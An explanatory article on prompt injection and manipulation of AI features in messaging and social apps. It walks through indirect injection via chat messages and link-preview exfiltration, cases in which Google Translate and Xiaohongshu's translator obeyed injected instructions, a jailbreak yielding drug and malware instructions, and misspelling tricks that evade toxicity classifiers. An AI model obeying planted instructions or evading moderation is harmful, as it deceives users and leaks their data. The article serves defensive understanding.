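# Prompt injection and manipulation of AI features in messaging and social apps

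## How AI features in chat and social apps can be manipulated

Messaging and social apps such as WhatsApp, Instagram, Slack and X now contain embedded AI features, which use machine learning to translate posts, screen them against the rules, summarise conversations, answer questions and handle support requests. Many of these features run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained to continue text, which can also follow instructions written in ordinary language. Much of the text they process comes from strangers, who can include instructions in it. Prompt injection means getting an LLM application to follow instructions placed in its input against the intent of its developer or user. The damage ranges from a silly translation to the loss of private messages, money or an account.

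### The features and their reach

| Feature | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Posts, comments, captions, speech in videos | Show readers a version of someone else's words |
| Moderation | Posts, images, profiles | Remove or demote a post, restrict an account, or let the post stand |
| Chat search and summaries | Messages and files that the user has permission to open | Answer the user privately, often with links |
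| Public reply assistants | The post that tags them, the thread around it, often web pages | Publish a reply that everyone can see |
| Support assistants | The customer's messages, help pages, account records | Answer questions, take bookings, change account details |

A translation feature only displays text, but a support assistant can also take actions, such as sending a password reset link. It does this by producing a tool call, a model output that the surrounding software executes as an action.

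Meta, which owns Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, publishes the fullest figures on reach. An average of 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of its apps in September 2026 (Meta, 2026). Many of them encounter the AI features without choosing to. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li told analysts that an LLM now automatically analyses every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram for qualities such as topic and tone. Meta can then use the results to rank and recommend posts and to enforce its content policies. Anyone with a public Instagram account can therefore feed text to one of Meta's models by posting it.

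On the same call, Mark Zuckerberg said that WhatsApp is the leading place where people use the Meta AI assistant and that more than a million businesses a week use Meta's business agents to talk to customers or complete sales. One of them, the Brazilian car rental company Movida, lets its agent handle a booking from the choice of vehicle to payment, and Li reported that 85% of conversations in that channel ended without human help. According to PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag*, more than 500 million people on each of Facebook and Instagram watch AI-translated videos every week. The newest product is Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in August 2026. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates and Zuckerberg says Muse accounts have topped* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October.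 Meta gave these numbers to investors as measures of use, and they do not show how much of the text these AI features process comes from people the user does not know.

### The path of one message

Suppose a tenants' association runs a group chat that anyone can join through a link. A stranger joins and posts a note about the boiler repair. In one sentence of the note, the stranger asks any AI assistant summarising the chat to report that the repair fund has moved to a new bank account.

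The app's servers store the note with all the others. At this stage, ordinary software has an exact record of who wrote it and when. Nothing else may happen for weeks. An attacker can plant text long before it has any effect, which Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, treats as one of the differences between assistants with a memory and a plain LLM that takes one input and returns one output.

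Then a member returns from holiday and asks the assistant what she missed about the boiler. The full history is usually too long to give the assistant, so the software retrieves a selection. It may choose the latest messages, those that share words with the question, or those whose embedding (a list of numbers representing a text's meaning) is closest to the question's. The stranger's note is about the boiler, so the software retrieves it. To get a message retrieved, an attacker only needs to write about something people will ask about.

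Next the software assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model receives when it produces an answer. The context usually starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which might tell the model to summarise chats politely and briefly. The retrieved messages and the member's question follow. Labels usually mark each part, but all the parts form one long sequence.

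The model receives that sequence as tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. It uses all of them to compute which token is likely to come next, adds a token to the sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The developer's rules, the member's question and the stranger's sentence are all inputs to the same calculation.

The app either displays the model's output or uses it to make a tool call. If the app displays it, the member may see a tidy summary containing the false bank details in the assistant's words, perhaps without the stranger's name. Displaying the output can also leak data. Many apps automatically fetch the address of any link to show a link preview, the title and image beneath it, and some load images in the same way. If the model has written private text into such an address, the fetch sends that text to whoever runs the site. Security researchers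 use the term exfiltration for moving private data to a place the attacker can read. In a tool call, the output specifies a function and the values to give it, such as a payment and its recipient, and the surrounding software runs the function.

### Why the model has no reliable marker between instructions and data

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples of the weakness in GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI sold to developers. In the first, the prompt asked for a translation from English into French, but the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to ignore that request and produce a taunt. GPT-3 produced the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a long warning that the text might contain trick instructions. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection" and explained that the examples mattered because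 developers were building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever a user typed and sending the combined string to the model.

Willison compared this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a program builds a database command by pasting in a username, an attacker can supply a "username" that contains another command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by putting a placeholder in the command and sending the username separately. The database then treats the username as a value, whatever characters it contains.

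LLMs have no equivalent of that gap. Developers can put special markers around the system prompt, the user's turn and retrieved material, and companies train their models to give the system prompt more weight. But this training only makes a model more likely to follow the system prompt. Tokens in the "data" portion can still change the output as an instruction would, and a warning such as Goodside's only adds more tokens to the same sequence. Willison had hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. One GPT-3 model already had them, and injections in the data slot still worked. Goodside then suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks within a fixed format, but Brian Mastenbrook found an input that appeared to get round that too. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling the separate-slots solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the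 current architecture.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, still trace the vulnerability to applications that mix developer instructions and third-party text in a single context with no reliable way to keep the two separate. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says the problem can't be solved once and then set aside.

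Cues about where text came from help models resist injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 web pages containing real injections, with each page supplied in four forms. When the researchers stripped a page to plain text, the models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs, and small models did so in 8%. When the page kept its HTML markup, which can reveal that a sentence is hidden from human readers, the rate fell to 1.1%. Part of that drop came from failed runs, since the longer HTML versions exceeded several models' input limits and a fifth of those runs ended in errors. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. Chat messages are mostly plain text, so a chat assistant gets few of the structural clues that helped with web pages. This is an inference from the web results, because the experiment tested only summaries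 and did not include a messaging app.

### Kinds of manipulation

Direct injection is prompt injection by the person talking to the model. For example, a customer might tell a bakery's ordering assistant that the shop has suspended its price list and that every cake now costs one euro, and the assistant confirms the order. Direct injection happened on Twitter within days of Willison's post. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup released remoteli.io, a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. Users soon got it to recite its own instructions, and one got it to post a threat against the president.

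In indirect injection, the instructions arrive in content that a third party wrote and the model reads, such as a message, post, image or web page. The tenants' chat is an example. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. They showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation could plant text where an application would later retrieve it, such as in a social media post or an email. In one demonstration they used the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

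They argued that when a model processes untrusted text it has retrieved, the effect resembles running a stranger's program. They also noticed that an attacker could state a goal and leave the model to work out the steps. Their demonstrations, on particular systems from early 2023, showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would succeed. Gavish adds that an indirect injection may need no input from the user, which matters for features that run automatically on every incoming message.

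A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that it was trained or instructed to refuse. For example, a chat app's assistant might refuse to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock, but answer when the user presents the question as a scene from a crime novel. The user gets forbidden content but no access to anyone's data. Attackers often combine jailbreaks with prompt injection, and Khodayari and colleagues found jailbreak-style language in 43% of the injections they collected.

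Evasion means altering content so that a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, misjudges it. For example, a seller of counterfeit watches might replace letters in the brand name with similar-looking symbols so that the moderation system rates the advertisement as harmless. Evasion is much older than LLMs, and it works even on classifiers that cannot follow instructions, because the altered content does not need to contain any. A moderation system built on an LLM is vulnerable to both evasion and prompt injection.

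A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. For example, a sports club's assistant can open every folder on the club's drive. A junior player who cannot open the committee's folder asks the assistant what the committee decided about the team, and it tells him. Indirect injection often works the same way. The stranger in the tenants' chat cannot speak to members as their assistant, but can get the assistant to do it. Chu's survey of 116 papers on agent security attributes every attack on tool use that it covers to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", where a principal is a party on whose behalf a program acts. This fits the confused deputy pattern, but the result deserves some caution because one person did all of the classifying.

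A feature can also fail when nobody has tricked the model. Suppose a hotel's support assistant can change the email address on a booking. Someone gives a booking number and a new address, and the assistant calls the function that makes the change. The model has interpreted the request correctly and done what its developer designed it to do, but the function doesn't check whether the person owns the booking. It lacks an authorisation check, a fixed test in ordinary code of whether the requester may perform an action, regardless of the model's output. Adding this check would fix the flaw, which making the model more resistant to injection would not, and would also stop an injected request for the same change. The distinction between a tricked model and a missing authorisation check is important for understanding the 2026 takeovers of Instagram accounts through the app's recovery assistant.

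### How common injections are

Khodayari and colleagues have produced the best count so far of prompt injections on the open web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches and removed tutorials and articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

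Very few of these injections look like attempts to steal anything, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. More than half tried to disrupt the AI system reading the page, usually by making it output nonsense. Thousands told AI systems to leave personal or copyrighted material alone or tried to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. Site owners planted four-fifths of the Common Crawl injections themselves, in many cases apparently to fend off scrapers. Only 220 came from user comments on forums, blogs and social media, the closest equivalent in the study to a stranger's post in a social app.

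That small number is weak evidence about the apps themselves. Common Crawl contains little content from behind logins, and the phrase list could not catch disguised wording, most other languages or text inside images. SecurityWeek reported that a similar scan by Google's security researchers found a comparable mixture of pranks, search-engine tricks, attempts to deter AI agents and some malicious attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google's scan used a repository of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, which includes forums and comment sections but excludes social media. Neither count therefore covers feeds or private chats, though Google says it has observed injections on social media and is keeping them for a separate study.

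In the web data, some site owners put prompt injections in page metadata, many of them in the fields that social and messaging apps read to build link previews. A user who shares a link to one of these pages may bring the instructions into a chat without seeing them.

Google found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Khodayari and colleagues. Attackers also appear to be varying their methods. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, contains 30,552 distinct dated injections, and the number of different combinations of attack type, placement and goal among them grew from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614 by the third quarter of 2026.

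Incentives seem to strongly affect how often people attempt prompt injection. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports hidden injections in 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, about 1%. The detector's precision was 86.1% in validation, meaning that some of the résumés it flagged had no injection, but the study still treats its estimate as a lower bound. Even allowing for the different methods, this rate is far higher than the eight in a million found for web pages. Job applicants have good reason to think that a machine will read their text and that its assessment will affect them. People who post under automated moderation or write to a company's support assistant are in much the same position.

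### What determines the damage

How serious a manipulation is depends more on the feature built around the model than on how clever the wording is. We can see this by asking four questions.

Who can put text in front of the model depends on the feature. Anyone with an account may be able to do so with a public reply assistant. A summary of a private channel should include text only from the channel's members, but outsiders' text can also reach the model if the assistant opens links, reads shared files or searches other channels. Greshake and colleagues also describe attackers persuading users to paste in the text themselves, which access settings cannot prevent.

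AI features differ in how much private data they can reach. A translation feature may have only the post in front of it, while a chat assistant may have years of messages. An attacker can sometimes exploit this data without seeing it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a seller who could write only the text attached to its own product and knew nothing about the customer. The text told a personal assistant to connect the product with whatever the assistant knew about its user. In three test environments, this raised users' approval rate for the product by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points, without any private information leaving the assistant. The tests show that this kind of manipulation is possible, but all the users were simulated by other models, so the figures are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

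The harm a manipulated AI feature can do depends on which actions or outputs it controls. The obvious danger is tool calls that move money or change an account. Plain text can also do harm if it contains a link that the app fetches automatically, or if readers trust the assistant more than they would trust the person who wrote the original message. Greshake and colleagues expected fraud to exploit this trust, with a chatbot vouching for a scam site. A moderation feature controls whether other people see a post.

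The victim may be the person using the feature, as in the tenants' chat, where a member could send her money to a stranger. Direct injection often harms the business that deployed the assistant, such as the one that now has to honour or cancel the sale of a one-euro cake. Sometimes the victim has never used the feature. For example, a public reply assistant may defame someone who has no account on the platform.

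## Translation tools that obey the text they should translate

Goodside's first injection in 2022 attacked GPT-3 while it was being used as a translator. Since then, Google, X and the Chinese app Xiaohongshu have started using LLMs for their translate buttons. Users have made Google Translate and Xiaohongshu return answers or extra text instead of a plain translation.

### Why an older translator ignores orders

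Older neural translation models learn from pairs of sentences in two languages, where each question is matched with the same question and each command with the same command. Given a German sentence meaning "stop translating and name the capital of Peru", such a model will most likely output that sentence in English. It may mistranslate the sentence or drop a word, but nothing in its training taught it that an input can change the task. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) relied on this in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* when they prepared test questions in several languages. They used mBART-50, a model tuned specifically for translation, because it has no tendency to answer questions.

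A general LLM can translate, answer questions or write code, and the developer selects the task with an instruction. If the text to be translated also contains an instruction, the model may follow that instruction instead of translating it, or partly do both.

LLMs asked to translate a text sometimes do something else with it, even when no attacker is involved. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a benchmark of how well LLMs know words in many languages, asked several fairly small models to translate sentences and often got background information about the sentence's subject. The prompts had to be reworded to make the task as explicit as possible. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a study of how to identify the LLM that produced a text, used a similar reminder when it had GPT-4o mini translate prompts into Persian and Mandarin. The model was told to translate any request for code or images instead of carrying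 it out, an instruction that a dedicated translation model such as mBART-50 would not need.

Companies can also train an LLM further on translation, which makes it more likely to stick to the task. Google Cloud's *Compare models* lists two options for paying developers: a "Translation LLM", which is built on Google's Gemini models and fine-tuned for translation, and a faster model descended from Google's original neural translator. The consumer app may use different versions.

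### Controlled tests in 2024

Sun and Miceli-Barone tested six model families that are now several generations old (T5, FLAN-T5, GPT-3, InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 2-chat), with sizes from 61 million to 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used the 817 English questions in TruthfulQA, a dataset for checking whether models answer factual questions truthfully, and made versions in German, French, Romanian and Russian. To attack the models, they prefixed the questions with a short instruction to answer them instead of translating them.

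BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, measures how much an output overlaps with a reference translation, which made it a poor measure of whether a model had translated a question or answered it. In one example, a good translation of a question scored 23 and an answer to it scored 39, because the answer happened to reuse more of the reference's words. Sun and Miceli-Barone instead counted how many outputs ended in a question mark.

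Averaged over the models, the prefix cut that share from 90% to 63% for German into English, and from 73% to 49% for English into German. The models did worse with English input even when there was no attack. The German averages may exaggerate this a little because T5 and FLAN-T5 only translated out of English. But the Russian tests included neither model and also showed a gap, with 90% into English and 71% out of it when there was no attack. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question is more distracting when it is in the language the model handles best.

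Larger models weren't reliably safer. When GPT-3 and InstructGPT translated from English into German or French, the mid-sized models resisted the prefix best and the largest did much worse. Two later OpenAI models of the same size as the largest reversed that decline. For Llama 2, one example translation in the prompt prevented the decline. The question-mark count is a crude measure because some Llama 2 models scored well by repeating the English question without translating it.

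In October 2024 the same researchers published a broader test, *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024). They attacked the systems in that year's WMT, an annual translation competition. These included nine general LLMs, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3, and four commercial online translators whose names the organisers withheld. One attack was a plain instruction to answer the question. Another gave a sentence and its finished translation, followed by a new task. This was meant to make the model apply the developer's instruction to the first sentence, treat the translation as finished and start the new task. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else.

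| Type of system | Judged as answers, no attack | Plain instruction | Finished translation, then a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| General LLMs | 6% | 46% | 39% |
| LLMs fine-tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% |
| Other designs | 6% | 22% | 30% |
| Commercial online translators | 7% | 14% | 32% |

Fine-tuning for translation clearly helped against the plain instruction, but the second attack removed most of the advantage. Miceli-Barone and Sun describe the commercial translators as strikingly robust, based on an average of several measures. By the judge's count alone, these translators still gave answers about a third of the time under the second attack.

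The row for other designs seems to be only weak evidence against the claim that older translators can't answer questions, because it mixes conventional translation models with systems of unknown design, and many of them translated poorly. The judge accepted only 62% of their outputs as translations even without an attack, so some of the apparent answers may be garbled text.

Attacks that added example data in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, mostly produced fewer answers. Miceli-Barone and Sun report that these attacks often caused the systems to produce irrelevant text, so a reader would see a broken translation rather than one steered by the attacker.

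The language of the attack also mattered. Two of the competition's language pairs, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, involved no English. The commercial translators did worse on the more elaborate attacks when these were in English than when they were in the source language. General LLMs did better on the plain instruction when it was in English, answering it less often. No widely known study has repeated these experiments with models from 2025 or 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be read as success rates against current apps.

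### Google Translate, February 2026

Google Translate is the best-documented case of a translation product following instructions in its input, though it is not a social app. People translate around a trillion words a month across Translate, Search and Google's visual translation tools, according to Sheets (2025) in *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate*.

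On 12 December 2025 Google started using Gemini for text translation to handle idioms and slang better. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, announced that it would begin in the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 other languages. The app had also gained a choice between "Advanced" mode, which uses Gemini, and "Fast" mode, according to Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations*. Most coverage of the February incident calls Fast mode "Classic". Advanced was the default, according to 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations*, so many people would have been using an LLM without choosing to.

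A Tumblr user called Argumate then found a way to make Google Translate answer questions. Argumate entered a question in Chinese and, on a new line, an English instruction to include the answer in parentheses. Google Translate translated the question correctly into English and sometimes gave an answer in place of the translated instruction. When Argumate asked whether it thought it was conscious, the answer was "(Yes)". Phonandroid's *Google Traduction se met curieusement à discuter avec les utilisateurs* shows a similar screenshot posted on X on 6 February.

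The next day someone repeated the tests and published the results on the discussion site LessWrong, as *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026). The tester used Firefox on Windows, with a connection routed through Chicago. All of Argumate's examples worked except a request for an opinion about Google's founders, which produced a refusal. The consciousness question got an answer about half the time.

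The tester then found that the trick worked when translating from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, and with factual questions and sums as well as philosophical ones. It didn't work when translating from English into other languages. It also failed if the instruction was in French, German or Japanese, or if it was on the same line as the question.

Rewording the instruction also made it fail, which the tester found hard to explain. One guess was that the original wording resembled something in Google's training instructions. But the screenshot on X used different wording and also got an answer, so no single phrase was necessary. The success rate was near 50% and testing lasted only one day, so some of the failures may have been bad luck.

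Other people got mixed results. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader reproduced the effect in desktop Firefox, but got an ordinary translation after making the browser identify itself as a phone. Several others couldn't reproduce it. In *Google Translate PWNED*, Haines had no Advanced option, and the tool translated the whole text, including the instruction. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that the behaviour appeared only in Advanced mode. These results are consistent with the LLM being the vulnerable part, although nobody outside Google could see which model handled a given request.

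Asking the translator what it was did not reliably identify the model behind it. It said it was a large language model trained by Google, which is plausible, but it also said it had a regular job and a family, and left a blank for its hair colour. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* rightly treats its claim to be Gemini 1.5 Pro as unreliable. The translator also answered "yes" when asked about consciousness, which the LessWrong tester read as the model's default when it lacks a chatbot's training to deny having feelings. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that the model was producing examples of possible answers. The job, family and blank hair colour support that view.

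The most serious outputs came from a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, who, according to The Decoder, used the same technique to get instructions for making methamphetamine and malware. This suggests that the restrictions on Google's chatbot did not fully carry over to the translator. The jailbreak gave forbidden content to the person typing, but it did not deceive anyone relying on a translation.

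Google had not commented when Android Authority covered the story on 9 February or, according to hi-tech.ua's *Google Translate has a chatbot mode powered by artificial intelligence*, by mid-February. No later statement or announced fix has come to light. The failed attempts to reproduce the trick could mean that Google quietly fixed the problem, but could equally mean that it serves different models to different regions and devices. The LessWrong tester considered reporting the problem but did not, because Google's AI bug bounty excluded prompt injection. Users who wanted to avoid the behaviour could switch to the older mode.

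### Xiaohongshu's translator, January 2025

About a year earlier, people had tried the same thing on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social and shopping app also known as RedNote. More than three million English-speaking users joined it in early 2025, when the United States seemed about to ban TikTok. Xiaohongshu hurriedly built an LLM-based translation feature and launched it on 18 January.

TechNode's *Xiaohongshu rolls out AI powered translation feature likely using GPT 4* (2025) describes one of the first tests. A user posted a comment that said "I love you" in English, followed by a request in parentheses for the translator to output its parameters. The request changed the output, which was "I love you" in Chinese followed by "model: GPT-4".

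That output is weak evidence that the feature ran on GPT-4. LLMs can misidentify themselves because the names of famous models are common in their training text, and Xiaohongshu had not confirmed which model it was using. Sui He (2026), in *Machine Translation in the Wild*, points to research on RedTrans, a 72-billion-parameter translation model that its developers say runs in a production setting linked to Xiaohongshu. Xiaohongshu's privacy policy refers to sending text to a "translation service provider". Neither source shows which model handled the comment in January 2025.

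Sui He's study is also the best evidence that this wasn't a single odd comment. It covers 6,723 user comments under 11 official posts about the feature, collected at the end of January 2025. Two LLMs both labelled 679 of them as tests of the translator, and Sui He examined a random 136 of those by hand. A small number contained instructions or structured prompts. Sui He writes that users could interact with the translator in this way only temporarily, before the platform restricted it. The study does not date the change, explain how Xiaohongshu made it, or count how many attempts worked.

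Many more people tested codes. One official post with a row of circles and triangles in its title asked for a translation, and users replied with Morse code, Braille and strings of numbers. The translator turned a list of character codes into "I LOVE YOU". This ability could let a coded instruction pass through a simple keyword filter and become readable only when the LLM decodes it. Nobody has shown such an attack on Xiaohongshu's translator, but decoding played a part in the 2026 theft from a crypto wallet linked to Grok, when Grok turned a Morse message into a command.

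### X's translator and a mistake without an attacker

X now translates posts with Grok, the LLM from Elon Musk's company xAI, instead of Google Translate. In January 2026 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, posted a message in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, thanking President Mohamed Muizzu for his Republic Day wishes. He also mentioned cooperation and wished Maldivians prosperity. Bizz Buzz's *Grok AI sparks row after mistranslating PM Modi’s Maldives post* (2026) reports that Grok's English version instead mentioned Independence Day, connected the Maldivian government with "anti-India campaigns" and suggested that Maldivian officials had joined protests. Relations between the two countries had recently been strained, and screenshots spread widely.

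Nothing in that report suggests that anyone planted an instruction. Grok badly mistranslated a normal greeting from Modi. The incident doesn't show whether anyone has deliberately steered X's translations, but it does show that an LLM translator can falsely attribute inflammatory claims to a head of government, and that the false version can circulate before most readers learn what the original said. Few people outside the Maldives read Dhivehi, so most people elsewhere could notice the error only if someone pointed it out.

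By April 2026, X had begun automatically translating foreign-language posts for many users (PiunikaWeb, 2026). After complaints, X added a way to switch this off, but only one language at a time. Readers can still tap "Show original" on a translated post, which helps if they know some of the language or paste the text into another translator.

### How much harm a steered translation could do

Suppose a seller in Seoul lists a used camera and admits in the Korean post that the shutter sticks, but adds a line telling any translation tool to describe the camera as fully working. If this works, a buyer who reads only English sees a fluent, ordinary advertisement and has no reason to doubt it.

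The seller could simply lie in Korean, so injection offers something extra only if the writer wants different readers to see different things. Korean speakers, including any who might report the post, would see an honest description with a strange sentence at the end. The seller could also blame the translator when the buyer complained. These advantages are useful to a fraudster, but narrower than the power to change what anyone says.

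Changing the translation of someone else's words would be worse, but also harder, because the attacker's text and the victim's text would have to reach the model together. If an app translates each post and comment separately, a hostile comment couldn't affect the translation of the post above it. A tool that translates a whole web page might process an article and its comments together. The LessWrong tester raised the possibility that instructions planted in a page could cause every visitor to see it mistranslated, but did not test website or document translation.

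None of the attacks on Google Translate or Xiaohongshu has a known victim. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* also found no sign of real harm. In the Google examples, the person who typed the instruction was also the one who saw the altered output, so these were direct injections, although the LessWrong post calls the technique indirect.

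The Xiaohongshu comment came closer to an attack on other people because it was public. Anyone else who tapped "translate" would have sent the same text to the same feature, making it an indirect injection for them. TechNode doesn't report whether other readers got the same result, and learning the supposed name of a model would not have hurt them. There is good evidence that a writer can add something to a translation, but no documented case of a writer using injection to give strangers a false translation that they believed.

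The Google technique would also have been awkward to use for fraud. It failed about half the time on some questions, and when it failed, the reader would see the instruction. It worked only when the instruction was in English and the text was being translated into English, so an English-speaking buyer who opened the original could have read the seller's instruction without knowing any Korean. A more capable attacker might find a better method, particularly if the app stores one successful translation and shows it to everyone.

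Readers may not check the translation, however. Sui He notes that people who tried codes on Xiaohongshu usually knew the right answer in advance, whereas people reading a foreign post usually don't. The successes with codes may have made users trust the feature more than they should. Sui He also cites a 2025 study by Qiu and Pym in which language learners believed mistranslated subtitles over their own understanding. People who don't know the language at all have even less basis for questioning a translation.

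A translation tool compromised by prompt injection may have little private data to leak. Xiaohongshu says in its privacy policy that it shares only the content to be translated, without usernames or other identifying details. The risk grows if a person or another system acts on the translation. For example, a moderator who can't read Korean might approve the camera advertisement because the English version looks fine.

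## Automated moderation and age checks

In the camera example, a human moderator approved an advertisement because the translation looked fine. On large platforms, software usually checks a post before any person does, and it may remove the post or restrict the account automatically. Some people try to get forbidden posts past this software, while others try to make it remove someone else's post or restrict their account. Age checks have a similar weakness, because a teenager who wants to see adult content only has to get the software to classify them as over 18.

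### How a score becomes a penalty

A moderation classifier takes a post and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. Perspective, a tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity, which roughly means rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. According to *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), a toxicity score of 0.7 means that about 7 out of 10 people would see the comment as toxic. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a vicious one that depends on an obscure reference.

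The platform then chooses a threshold for each action. Suppose a football club's forum receives 1,000 comments a day, 50 of them abusive, and hides any comment that scores 0.8 or more. This might hide 35 of the abusive comments and 10 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 might hide 45 of the abusive comments but also 60 harmless ones, so more than half of the hidden comments would be harmless. The club might therefore hide only comments that score at least 0.8 and have a volunteer review those between 0.6 and 0.8.

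A fan whose insult scores 0.85 can alter the text to lower its score, which is called evasion. The insult doesn't have to look friendly, because a score of 0.79 gets it to the volunteer and 0.59 gets it published. A rival fan who wants a harmless comment removed could report it as abuse or provoke its author into using words that score highly. If the club uses an LLM as its moderator, the first fan could also try prompt injection. A writer can sometimes avoid the moderation system by getting another feature to publish the material, as happened on X when Grok posted links despite the advertising rules.

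### Early evasion experiments

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested Perspective soon after its launch. Its website let anyone type a phrase and see its toxicity score. The researchers made small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the offensive words in nine insulting phrases that the website gave as examples. People could still read the insults easily, but the scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. A change that worked on a word in one phrase was also likely to work in others, so an attacker could build a list of altered words to reuse.

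Perspective also made the opposite mistake, giving harmless phrases high toxicity scores. When the researchers added "not" to the same phrases, turning them into statements that someone was not an idiot, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. The classifier seemed to respond much more to the offensive word than to the meaning of the sentence.

Nine phrases are too few to estimate how often evasion would succeed. The researchers could also see the score while they experimented, which most people posting a comment can't do. However, Perspective returned scores fast enough for publishers to show them to commenters as they typed, which would have given an evader the same help.

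In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research and tried six automatic ways of altering hateful posts. Some changed spelling, some changed the spacing between words, and some added harmless words. The researchers measured the results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones.

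Five of the classifiers treated each word as a unit, so a misspelled word could become one they had never seen. An attack that combined two of the methods reduced these classifiers' F1 scores from between 0.36 and 0.79 to 0.01 or less. The other two classifiers looked at short runs of characters, many of which stay the same when a word is misspelled. Their scores fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55, so they still caught some hate speech.

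Adding friendly words to a hateful post doesn't make it less hateful, but a classifier that weighs all the words in the post may give it a lower score. Training the classifiers on altered posts restored most of their performance against this method and against misspellings, but it barely helped the word-based classifiers against one of the changes to spacing.

Gröndahl and colleagues also repeated the earlier test on Perspective. The altered phrases from 2017 now scored between 0.38 and 0.94, so Google had improved the system. Their combined attack still brought all nine phrases below 0.40, the threshold below which Perspective called a comment unlikely to be toxic. Perspective also still produced false alarms, as when adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its score from 0.03 to 0.82.

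After Google updated Perspective again in 2022, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) built a new set of test sentences for *Critical Perspectives* and found "troubling shortcomings" in how it handled several categories of toxic language. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026 and Google will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the closure means for researchers, who had come to rely on Perspective to measure toxicity.

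### LLMs as moderators

A classifier like Perspective learns from labelled examples, so a platform that changes its rules may have to collect new examples and retrain the classifier. With an LLM, the platform can write its policy in the prompt in ordinary language, and moderators can change the rules by editing a sentence. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) identifies this as a large part of the appeal. The paper also lists prompt injection among the well-known ways around such systems and argues that a policy in a prompt isn't reliable enough by itself.

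*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that reads the policy and the post together and estimates the probability that the post breaks the policy. The platform can compare this probability with a threshold, as it would with a Perspective score. The paper's sample prompt also includes the account's name, bio and recent posts, all written by the person under review, so an injected instruction could reach the model even if the post itself contained nothing unusual.

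In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that read a written policy and decide whether a text breaks it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to apply several policies to each text. The larger model got every decision right on 46.3% of the texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from. One wrong decision failed the whole text, so the larger model may still have gotten more than half of its individual decisions right.

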